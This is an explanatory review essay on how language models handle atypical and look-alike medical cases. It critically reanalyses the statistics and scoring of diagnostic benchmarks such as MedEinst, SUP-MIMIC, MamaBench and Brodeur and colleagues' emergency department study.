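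Guessing would be a poor result on the altered cases, because one diagnosis should be clearly more likely. Suppose two diseases are equally likely in the original case, and one of the findings is five times as common in the first disease as in the second. Without that finding, the odds favor the second disease by 5 to 1. Adding a finding that is five times as common in the second disease raises the odds to 25 to 1. This assumes the findings are independent. If these probabilities are realistic, the altered cases should be much easier than the originals, but the models did far worse on the altered versions of cases they had solved.

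The probabilities may be unrealistic. Few doctors would consider two diagnoses equally likely in a young smoker with sudden chest pain, a previous pneumothorax and a relative who has had one. That original case looks like a textbook pneumothorax, so the filter may not have selected uncertain cases at all. Without a physician's diagnosis of each original case, it is hard to know how many were typical.

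The test also lacks a neutral edit, which would show how often a model changes its diagnosis when an irrelevant sentence changes. Liao and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four other small models and found that deleting irrelevant skin details could change a diagnosis from an allergic or skin disease back to a groin hernia. Some of GPT-5's 558 other errors may come from this kind of instability.

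The three reviewing models were also among the models tested. This probably doesn't explain the high trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because selecting cases whose new diagnosis they accepted should have helped them. For every pair, at least two of the three models accepted the new diagnosis when it was shown to them. Accepting a suggested diagnosis is easier than producing it. Similarly, the models in Jullien and colleagues' study could confirm a fact that they failed to use.

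### Whether the models noticed the finding

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three categories. In "blindness", the model's written reasoning never mentions the decisive finding. In "underthinking", the reasoning mentions the finding but does not follow up on its implications. In "overthinking", the model explains the finding away, sometimes by inventing a mechanism that makes it fit the old diagnosis.

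For GPT-5, the figures are 35% for not mentioning the decisive finding, 43% for underthinking and 22% for overthinking. The paper's text gives the last two as shares of the errors in which GPT-5 had mentioned the finding, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of all its errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in about 65% of its errors, and about two thirds of those were underthinking and one third overthinking.

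This suggests, but does not prove, that the more common problem is giving the finding too little weight. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what affected its answer. It may leave out a finding that shifted the probabilities, or discuss at length one that had no effect. A second reason for caution is that GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, although human experts checked a subset and mostly agreed.

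### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible, and call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They suggest that a better model has learned the usual patterns so well that it filters out evidence against them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy, and both had trap rates above 50%.

The other results support this only weakly. Across the 15 language models tested individually, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is about 0.49, but it falls to about 0.26 without the two weakest models, Lingshu-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model with lower baseline accuracy than GPT-5, had the highest trap rate, 66%. Lingshu-7B had the lowest, 37%, but it solved only 15% of the original cases and 3% of the pairs. GPT-5 solved the most pairs.

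A weak model can have a low trap rate because its errors are scattered over many diseases. The rate also includes only pairs whose original case the model got right, so each model's rate comes from a different set of pairs. Some diseases were much harder than others. For example, trap rates for pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) were high in almost every model, while those for influenza varied widely. Chen and colleagues attribute the high rates to false associations in the training text, but they didn't examine that text.

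A later test, *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It used 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses. A three-person medical team wrote every case by hand and changed as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis.

| Model | Original cases right | Altered partners wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55% | 50% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 72% | 35% |
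| Kimi K2.5 | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 26% |

The two most accurate models misdiagnosed the fewest altered cases. Adewuyi and colleagues also call their measure a bias trap rate, but it counts any wrong answer on the altered case, whether or not the model repeated the original diagnosis. By that count, GPT-5's rate in MedEinst would be 71%. The two tests use different cases, so the difference between 71% and GPT-5.4's 26% doesn't show how much the newer model improved.

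Counting every error also mixes fixation on the first diagnosis with ordinary unreliability. Adewuyi and colleagues report all four possible outcomes for GPT-4o when it could consult medical reference texts. In a basic version of that setup, it got 155 original cases right but missed 61 of their altered partners (39%). It also got 130 altered cases right but missed 36 of the matching originals, so the "trap rate" would have been 28% with the order reversed. Fixation on the first diagnosis therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 39%.

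A third experiment suggests that stronger models make different kinds of errors. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models the findings of real published cases one at a time and let them wait for more or commit to a diagnosis. Three other models had marked the point at which only one of ten listed diagnoses still fitted. Qwen3-8B committed before that point in 99% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 35%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25%. But larger and later models often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Turning on "thinking" mode made seven of the models commit early in at least 94% of cases.

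In 318 of the cases, Feng and colleagues also inserted a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Using a strongly misleading finding instead of a weak one cut accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since the inserted finding is evidence for the wrong disease. But models still shifted toward that disease when the finding came after the point where only the correct diagnosis was supposed to remain.

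### Pairs of real patients

Computer-generated cases leave out much of what makes real patients hard to diagnose. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs made from the records of real intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a large anonymized American database. A model received 448 items about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, mostly from the first 24 hours in intensive care, and had to determine whether the patient had a particular diagnosis. The hospital's diagnosis codes served as the correct answers.

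The test covers 200 diagnoses. For each one, Yu and colleagues used a statistical program to find the 20 items that best predicted it, then paired patients based on how closely they matched on those items. In one kind of pair, the patients look similar but only one has the diagnosis. In the other, the patients look very different but both have it, which tests whether a model can recognize less familiar forms of a disease. A pair counts as right only if the model is right about both patients.

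The table shows five of the 13 models. Its middle column is calculated from the scores for single patients and the scores for pairs. When only one of two patients has a disease, a model that is right about exactly one of them must have given both the same answer.

| Model | Similar patients: both right | Similar patients: same answer for both | Different-looking patients: both right |
|---|---|---|---|
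| GPT-4o | 37% | 62% | 30% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 52% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 64% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 75% | 22% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 50% | 25% |

GPT-4o told similar patients apart more often than the other models did, but it still gave both patients the same answer in well over half of the pairs. The models clearly tended to answer "no", which would produce much the same result as failing to use the findings that distinguish the patients. GPT-4o correctly answered "no" for 85% of patients without the disease but "yes" for only 50% of those with it. When Yu and colleagues lowered the confidence required for a "yes", the share of patients with the disease that GPT-4o recognized rose by about 13 percentage points.

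Larger models in the same family did somewhat better. The version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got both answers right in 21% of similar pairs and 29% of different-looking pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version did so in 27% and 34%. The gains are small, but they also count against the claim that more capable models are easier to trap.

Yu and colleagues sorted the models' 128,904 errors by reading the explanations. In 34% of the errors, the model considered findings separately instead of combining them. In another 23% it gave findings the wrong weight, in 23% it confused the diagnosis with the patient's other illnesses, and in 20% it mentioned a key laboratory result but ignored it in the final answer. As with GPT-5's errors in MedEinst, the models had often mentioned the relevant evidence.

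The published results contradict each other in places. Mistral-7B was reportedly right about both patients in 28% of the different-looking pairs but about only 16% of the individual patients in them, which is impossible if both figures cover the same pairs. Qwen2.5-14B's figures conflict in the same way, by a smaller margin. At least three of the printed examples of errors on the different-looking pairs are "yes" answers, although every patient in those pairs has the diagnosis. According to the abstract, accuracy was lower on both kinds of pair than on the basic single-patient test, but all 13 models scored higher on individual patients in the similar pairs than on that test.

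The questions may also be unfair. The 200 diagnoses include sleep disorders and wear in the neck bones, which a doctor could hardly confirm from a day of intensive care measurements. Three physicians tried some sample cases and agreed that the 448 items were enough for a reliable diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues don't report how often the physicians were right. Because two similar patients can differ in hundreds of ways, the test can't show which difference a model missed. The test makes up for this by using combinations of findings that real patients had.

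### Asking the model to write the decisive change

Another way to test whether a model knows which findings matter is to have it write the altered case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 exam questions from MedQA. After a model answered a question, they picked a different option as the target and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the patient that would make the target correct. The model then answered its rewritten question. The attempt counted as valid if the model chose the target and the change was small and plausible.

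One question asks for the first dose of heparin, which prevents clotting, for a 50 kg patient. The calculation is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B correctly doubled the patient's weight to reach the target of 3,000 units. In another question, a young man has the signs of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. GPT-4o mini changed him to a woman, which did not change the answer.

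| Model | Original questions right | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 82% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72% | 11% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55% | 18% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid, and MedGemma produced 95 of them. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change was plausible but the model's answer didn't switch to the target. In 175, the model changed too much. In 104, it more or less restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts, and in 8 the output was unreadable.

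The total is low partly because the researchers always chose the first option that differed from the model's answer as the target, whether or not a small change could make it correct. The heparin question happened to have an easy target, 30 units, which would be the right dose only for a patient who weighed 1 kg. The target in the Crohn's question probably required changing the patient's illness to a different bowel disease, which takes more than one small edit.

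The plausibility ratings are also uncertain. GPT-4o mini rated 837 of the attempts, including its own, and MedGemma rated the other 63. No clinician checked any of them. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as a way to find cases that need expert review.

The 385 unchanged answers are the most relevant to look-alike cases, but their cause is unclear. The model may have written a change that didn't affect the correct answer, as GPT-4o mini did. Or it may have written a change that did affect it and then repeated its earlier answer, which would be the error MedEinst tries to measure. A physician could answer the rewritten questions to show which happened.

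## How models perform on real atypical patients

A model that fails an altered question may not fail on a real patient. Researchers wrote many of those questions so that the familiar answer would be wrong, whereas even an atypical patient usually shows several clues to the correct diagnosis. Real cases have their own difficulties, such as missing results and irrelevant detail. Models have scored badly in some tests on real cases and higher than physicians in others, and much of the difference comes from how the cases were written and the answers marked.

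### Published case reports

Case reports in medical journals are one source of atypical patients. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) turned 3,562 reports from 2012 to 2020 into four-option questions. GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis 87.9% of the time, Llama 3 70B 85.7% and the medical model Meditron-70B 85.6%. Given only the first fifth of each report, GPT-4o still scored 76.8%.

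The wrong options were probably too easy for these scores to show that models handle unusual patients well. Even the weakest of the 13 models, Meerkat, scored 77%. A program picked the wrong options from the official list of diagnosis codes because their wording resembled that of the correct diagnosis. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes skin cancers, the alternatives included "Kearns-Sayre syndrome, right eye" and "Goniosynechiae, right eye". Few doctors would confuse either condition with Gorlin syndrome. A test of look-alike cases needs wrong options that share the patient's findings.

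Perets and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis without giving options, and scored each answer by how similar its text was to the correct answer. GPT-4o averaged 0.764 on this measure. But the deliberately wrong options averaged 0.68 to 0.70, so the score is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o was right. The collection also has no matching set of typical patients, so it can't be used to tell whether atypical ones are harder.

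An older and much smaller study, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (2024), did sort its cases by how atypical they were. Shikino and colleagues tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on 25 vignettes based on real patients. A Japanese journal had published the vignettes only a week earlier, so the model can't have memorized them.

| How atypical | Cases | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in top five |
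|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (most) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

(These counts come from the list of individual cases. The paper's summary table gives 4 instead of 5 for the mildest group, which doesn't fit its own total of 11.)

ChatGPT correctly ranked ectopic pregnancy first in one case, but it missed an aortic dissection in a 60-year-old man, one of the most atypical cases. Its top five diagnoses included the right one in 9 of the 15 less atypical cases and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. The paper reports this difference as just statistically significant (P = .048), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a P value of about .10.

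The AI's first guess was correct in only three of the 25 cases, but the doctors' own score would be about zero, because the journal had collected patients whom doctors first misdiagnosed. Every vignette came with that initial misdiagnosis.

### Six fingers and one kidney

Images allow a cleaner comparison between typical and atypical patients. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 ordinary ones and asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has. Average accuracy fell from 71% on typical images to 28% on atypical ones.

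| | Typical images right | Atypical images right | Textbook answer given to atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78% | 26% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 71% | 25% | 62% |

When the models were wrong, they had usually described normal anatomy. GPT-5 was wrong about 56% of the atypical images and described normal anatomy in 49% of the atypical images. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

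The paper's conclusion that larger models don't do better on unusual anatomy is based on the two Qwen rows. The larger Qwen model, with more than 100 times as many parameters, scored 7 points higher than the smaller one on typical images but less than 1 point higher on atypical ones. In the same results, accuracy on atypical images rose from 27% for GPT-5 Nano to 32% for GPT-5 Mini and 44% for GPT-5, and from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 24% for the 27-billion one. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their GPT-5 and Gemini models, and the versions may differ in other ways, but the Qwen result clearly isn't a general rule.

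Warning the models that rare variants were possible raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of those tested, but lowered it by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. Longer reasoning changed accuracy on atypical images by at most 4 points in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is good evidence that a model can give a familiar answer even when an image contradicts it, because a sixth finger is unambiguous. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis from text, because once a radiologist has written "horseshoe kidney" in the record, a model reading that record doesn't have to recognize one.

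### Final diagnoses, differentials and partial credit

Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, April 2026). The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

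Mass General Brigham announced in a press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential. The second figure comes from scoring that gives no partial credit. A commentary by Peter Attia MD gives approximate results with and without partial credit.

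| Task | Score with partial credit | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | About 75% | Over 80% |
| Final diagnosis | About 85% to 95% | Under 40% |

To pass under strict scoring, a model had to include every correct option and leave out every incorrect one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question lists six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all six right only 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of the time, so it would fail about 82% of such questions despite judging three quarters of the diseases correctly. With the same accuracy per disease, it would fail less often on questions that listed fewer diseases.

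Giving partial credit narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In Rao and colleagues' statistical model, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on final diagnoses than on differentials. This is a real weakness, but much smaller than the press release suggests.

Their overall score, PrIME-LLM, also needs careful interpretation. It is the area of a pentagon whose corners are set by a model's accuracy in five domains, expressed as a share of the largest possible area. A model with the same accuracy *a* in every domain scores *a*², so 88% accuracy throughout gives a score of 0.77. Grok 4's leading score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that it got 22% of the questions wrong.

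Rao and colleagues interpret the weak differentials as premature closure, with models settling on a single answer. The failure rate can't establish that, because a model fails whether it names one disease and stops or adds one far-fetched disease to its list. Leaving aortic dissection off the list could be fatal for a patient, while adding an unlikely disease may take only a moment's thought to dismiss.

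The study is also a poor guide to how models perform on atypical patients. Its cases are public teaching material, Rao and colleagues turned off the models' optional reasoning settings, and no physicians took the test for comparison.

### When the model has to ask

Most tests give the model the patient's information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues required 32 models to request it, one item at a time, in 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital, and planning long-term treatment. Overall scores ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

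The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round, so they never received genetic results needed to choose the treatment. Models that obtained more information also scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). The additional information may have improved their scores, or more capable models may be better at both requesting information and diagnosing.

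Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but about two thirds of the 323 had been partly right, and the last round required a more exact answer. In one case, many models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute myeloid leukemia but lost credit because they didn't give the full subtype. Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct in the last, mostly because of the same stricter standard.

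The models also differed greatly in how often they corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against treating fixation on an early diagnosis as inherent to language models.

The models' written reasoning would often not have warned a reader that the diagnosis was incomplete. On a standard 10-point scale for written clinical reasoning, 91% of the responses scored as high quality. A search of the same responses found anchoring, premature closure or similar errors in fewer than 9%.

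### Cases on which models beat physicians

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long published cases in which an expert tries to diagnose a puzzling patient. Few of these patients would be mistaken for textbook cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of these cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 52%. It did better than physicians on the 101 cases for which their answers were available.

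Memorization doesn't seem to explain this. O1-preview included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

According to NEJM Clinician, Google's AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians on over 300 of the journal's cases, even though it saw only the history of the illness and the physicians also saw test results.

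Another system, CaBot, was tested on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American program for people whose doctors can't explain their symptoms. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports that CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them. The network had confirmed a diagnosis for 26 of the patients, and CaBot correctly identified 13 of those. For the rest, reviewers could compare its answer only with a suspected diagnosis, so the 13 are better evidence. Getting 13 of 26 right is still impressive, since these patients had probably seen many doctors.

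Brodeur and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians each gave a differential at three points in each visit. Two other physicians, who mostly couldn't tell which answers came from the model, judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
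|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

O1's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. By the time patients were admitted, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients.

Large language models had a similar advantage over less experienced doctors in a Chinese study of 154 emergency patients, *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*. DeepSeek-V3 gave the correct main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases and ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 each did so in 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency physicians.

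These results are hard to dismiss, and o1 is an old model by late 2026 standards. But most randomly selected emergency patients have typical presentations, and the published comparison doesn't report atypical cases separately. If about a third of the 76 patients were atypical, as in the Tokyo outpatient study, o1 could have reached its 51 correct answers at triage by getting 45 of 50 typical patients right and only 6 of 26 atypical ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the total doesn't rule it out.

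O1-preview also showed no clear advantage on the measure most relevant to the danger of look-alike cases. In 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on the list of possible diagnoses. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly better than that of GPT-4, senior physicians or residents.

The study's most quoted result also has a scoring problem. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview scored 89% and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. The Substack author allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme awarded points for each correct item but deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. This gave long answers an advantage over focused ones. Rao and colleagues' strict scoring has the opposite fault, because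 a single extra item could make the model fail the whole question. The two studies came out within three weeks of each other and seem to contradict each other about differentials, but they measured different things. The o1-preview study measured whether the list included the right disease, while Rao and colleagues measured whether the entire list was correct.

### Classic and less obvious emergencies

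ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's health service for the general public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how it judged the urgency of care in patient vignettes, which researchers repeated with changes to details such as the patient's race and gender. The test took place in January 2026, when the service apparently ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising a less urgent response than the patient needed.

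That figure covers only two emergencies, both of which were still developing. The supplement also gives results for four classic ones.

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

These results seem to fit the expected pattern, with perfect performance on textbook emergencies and poor performance on subtler cases. The dissection patient had the textbook "tearing" pain, so a vignette with stabbing pain and a weak pulse would have been a more useful test.

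Across all six emergencies, the service under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33, so the contrast depends heavily on one scenario.

In these failures, ChatGPT Health identified the disease but gave too much weight to reassuring signs. One response recognized probable early ketoacidosis and still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The asthma responses treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, despite a raised carbon dioxide level that pointed to failing breathing. The response format may have contributed, because the service had to choose one of four levels of urgency and couldn't ask a question first.

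### Who selected the findings?

Nearly every result so far is open to the objection that a clinician had already done part of the diagnostic work. The writer of a case report knows the diagnosis, includes the findings that led to it and can leave out many that did not. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that language models do well on the classic case format but may be unhelpful or unsafe when the information is unstructured or incomplete. Brodeur and colleagues concede that tidied-up cases may overstate how well models would do in practice.

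Some studies of hospital data support the objection. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) reports that language models did far worse at diagnosing rare diseases from real hospital notes than earlier work on curated cases had suggested. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describes a test by Hager and colleagues on 2,400 real patients in which the models' performance depended on the amount and order of the information they received. However, that test used models built on Llama 2, which are now several generations out of date.

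The Boston emergency study is the best reply to the concern that o1 depends on a clinician's careful summary, because it used the records as staff had left them. Co-author Adam Rodman told NPR, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." o1's lead was largest at triage, when the notes were thinnest, but it should have been smallest there if the model had depended on a careful summary.

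The two physicians read the same text as o1 and couldn't question the patient, examine them or notice how ill they looked. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro describes the task as giving a blinded second opinion, which is different from making decisions in real time. The study shows that o1 was better at interpreting a chart, but it didn't test whether o1 would do better than a doctor who could see the patient.

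Even an untidy record is selective, because a nurse or doctor decided what to ask, examine and write down. When a chart is incomplete, as many were in the Swedish study, a model that only reads it lacks whatever information the doctor didn't collect or record. The model could help by asking for a missing examination, but Braitsch and colleagues found that models often stop asking too soon.

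## Checking a diagnosis against the findings that do not fit

Models' answers often include the decisive finding but still give the familiar diagnosis, so several research groups have tried to make models account for every finding before they answer. In the basic method, which can also be done with pen and paper, the clinician or program lists the patient's findings before naming any disease and marks each one as present, absent or not recorded. The clinician or program then checks which findings support each candidate diagnosis, which contradict it and which expected ones are missing.

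The order matters because a first impression steers attention, as it did for the chess players. A doctor who has settled on a heart attack tends to list the findings that fit one. The "not recorded" mark distinguishes a pulse that nobody checked from a normal one.

### How ECR-Agent scores a diagnosis

Chen and colleagues automated this method in ECR-Agent, a system they published alongside their paired cases and built on the open model Qwen3-32B. It handles each patient in five steps:

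1. The model names five candidate diagnoses from its first impression. Separately, it lists the findings and marks their status. It may mark a finding "absent" only if the text explicitly rules it out, with a word such as "no" or "denies".
2. For each candidate, the program loads a stored map of the disease's findings. It then searches PubMed, an index of medical papers, and OpenTargets, a database about diseases and drug targets, mainly for discriminating findings.
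3. The model labels how each piece of disease knowledge relates to the patient, for example as a match or a conflict.
4. The program works backward from each disease to the findings it should produce. If one isn't on the patient's list, the model rereads the case, and if it still finds nothing, the finding counts as missing.
5. The program scores each candidate. The model then chooses a diagnosis after seeing the scores, its own first impression and similar cases that the system solved earlier.

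The score is a weighted count:

score = (match weight × matches) − (conflict weight × conflicts) − (missing weight × missing findings)

Take an invented patient with chest pain, and let "conflict" mean only that a finding counts against the disease.

| Finding | Status | Heart attack | Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe chest pain | Present | Match | Match |
| ST changes | Present | Match | Not counted |
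| Raised troponin | Present | Match | Not counted |
| High cholesterol | Present | Match | Not counted |
| Pain abrupt and worst at the start | Present | Conflict | Match |
| Weak pulse in the left arm | Present | Conflict | Match |
| Widened aortic shadow on X-ray | Not recorded | Not counted | Missing |

Heart attack has four matches and two conflicts, while dissection has three matches and one missing finding. With weights of 1 for a match, 2 for a conflict and 1 for a missing finding, the scores are:

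heart attack = 4 − (2 × 2) = 0

dissection = 3 − 1 = 2

If a conflict counts for only 0.5, the score for heart attack rises to 4 − (0.5 × 2) = 3, dissection stays at 2, and the ranking reverses. The two tie at 2 when a conflict counts for 1. The diagnosis therefore depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, and Chen and colleagues don't report the weights they used.

A better weight for each finding, based on Bayes' rule, would be the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weights would then add up to the total change in the log odds. In the earlier odds example, a weak pulse would add 3.0 to the log odds of dissection and ST changes would subtract 2.3. A weighted count gives all matches the same value, so high cholesterol, which many healthy people have, counts as much toward heart attack as ST changes do. The count also ignores how common each disease is, which may help surface a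 rare disease that the model would otherwise miss but could also produce many false alarms.

The penalty for missing findings is harder to defend. A test nobody has done shouldn't change the odds, yet this patient's dissection score drops by a point because nobody took an X-ray. Doctors order fewer tests for a disease they don't suspect, so the penalty will often fall on the diagnosis they have overlooked. The penalty may do less harm in computer-generated cases, where the patient probably doesn't have any symptom the text leaves out.

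### How much the checking helped

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B alone, then with the evidence check, and finally with the check and a memory of solved cases.

| Version | Original cases right | Both cases right | Trap rate | Altered partner right | Other error on partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25% | 11.86% | 43.46% | 29% | 27% |
| With the evidence check | 55.49% | 19.94% | 38.32% | 36% | 26% |
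| With the check and memory | 69.49% | 24.21% | 33.75% | 35% | 31% |

The last three columns cover only the pairs whose original case the system got right, and the last two are calculated from the other columns. The full system solved both cases in 24.21% of pairs, compared with 15.78% for GPT-5 alone. That is a large improvement for a fairly small open model, but the system still failed at least one case in about three quarters of the pairs.

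The falling trap rate also makes the memory look more useful than it was. Adding it cut the rate from 38% to 34%, but the share of altered partners that the system got right didn't rise. The system repeated the old diagnosis less often and made other errors more often. (The pairs differ from row to row, and those that only the full system got into may have been harder.)

The memory came from 853 training cases that Chen and colleagues had made by the same process as the test cases. Most of the 49 diseases had at most 20 training cases each. When ECR-Agent got a training case wrong, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds. If ECR-Agent reached the right diagnosis, the system stored its reasoning and updated its map of the disease. ECR-Agent could therefore learn from this memory how the collection describes each disease and which findings determine the diagnosis in its answer key.

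The ablation, which compares a system with and without a component, limits how much of the gain this could explain. Memory added 4.3 of the 12.4 percentage points gained on whole pairs, or about a third, and 14.0 of the 29.2 points gained on original cases, or about half. The rest came from the evidence check, assuming that the version without memory used none of the stored disease maps. Some of that remaining gain may have come from the check's searches of the medical literature, which Qwen3-32B alone didn't have. Giving plain Qwen3-32B the same 853 solved cases as examples would help, as would running ECR-Agent on pairs written by physicians, such as those in MamaBench.

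The reasoning can also be wrong when the diagnosis is right. In the published example, ECR-Agent correctly diagnosed a pulmonary embolism in the young smoker with an earlier leg clot, but its summary included the false claim that the clot "rules out" a collapsed lung. It also listed a previous collapsed lung as a match, although the altered case no longer included that detail. It penalized the diagnosis of collapsed lung because the text mentioned no imaging, but didn't penalize pulmonary embolism, which doctors also confirm by imaging. Pulmonary embolism had four matches and collapsed lung had two, so these errors probably didn't change the diagnosis, but a doctor who relied on the summary might wrongly stop looking for a collapsed lung.

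### A second check before the answer

Feng and colleagues, whose step-by-step test showed models committing too early or waiting too long, built a checking system in September 2026 that doesn't use a score. The model proposes a diagnosis, and the same model in a fresh context acts as a "witness". The witness has to explain which findings favor the proposal over rival diagnoses, quote them from the record, and name any missing information that could change the choice. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. The system submits the diagnosis only if the quotations pass and the witness accepts the proposal and reports no important gap. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

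Both steps draw on a reference collection built from published case reports, excluding those used in the test. Each entry covers a pair of diseases that doctors confuse, and records what the two have in common, which finding separates them and in what circumstances. Some researchers think doctors lack this kind of knowledge when they mistake one disease for another.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with checks | Gave no answer, alone | Gave no answer, with checks |
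|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% | 85.3% | 59.8% | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% | 75.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% | 68.4% | 39.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 62.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% |

The largest gains come mostly from getting the model to answer more often, because the test counts a missing answer as an error. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 85% of the cases it answered without the checks and 93% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in about 70% of the cases it answered, with or without the checks. Kimi K2.6's results are better evidence that the checks improve the diagnosis itself, since the model nearly always answered and the share of its answers that were right rose from 64% to 80%.

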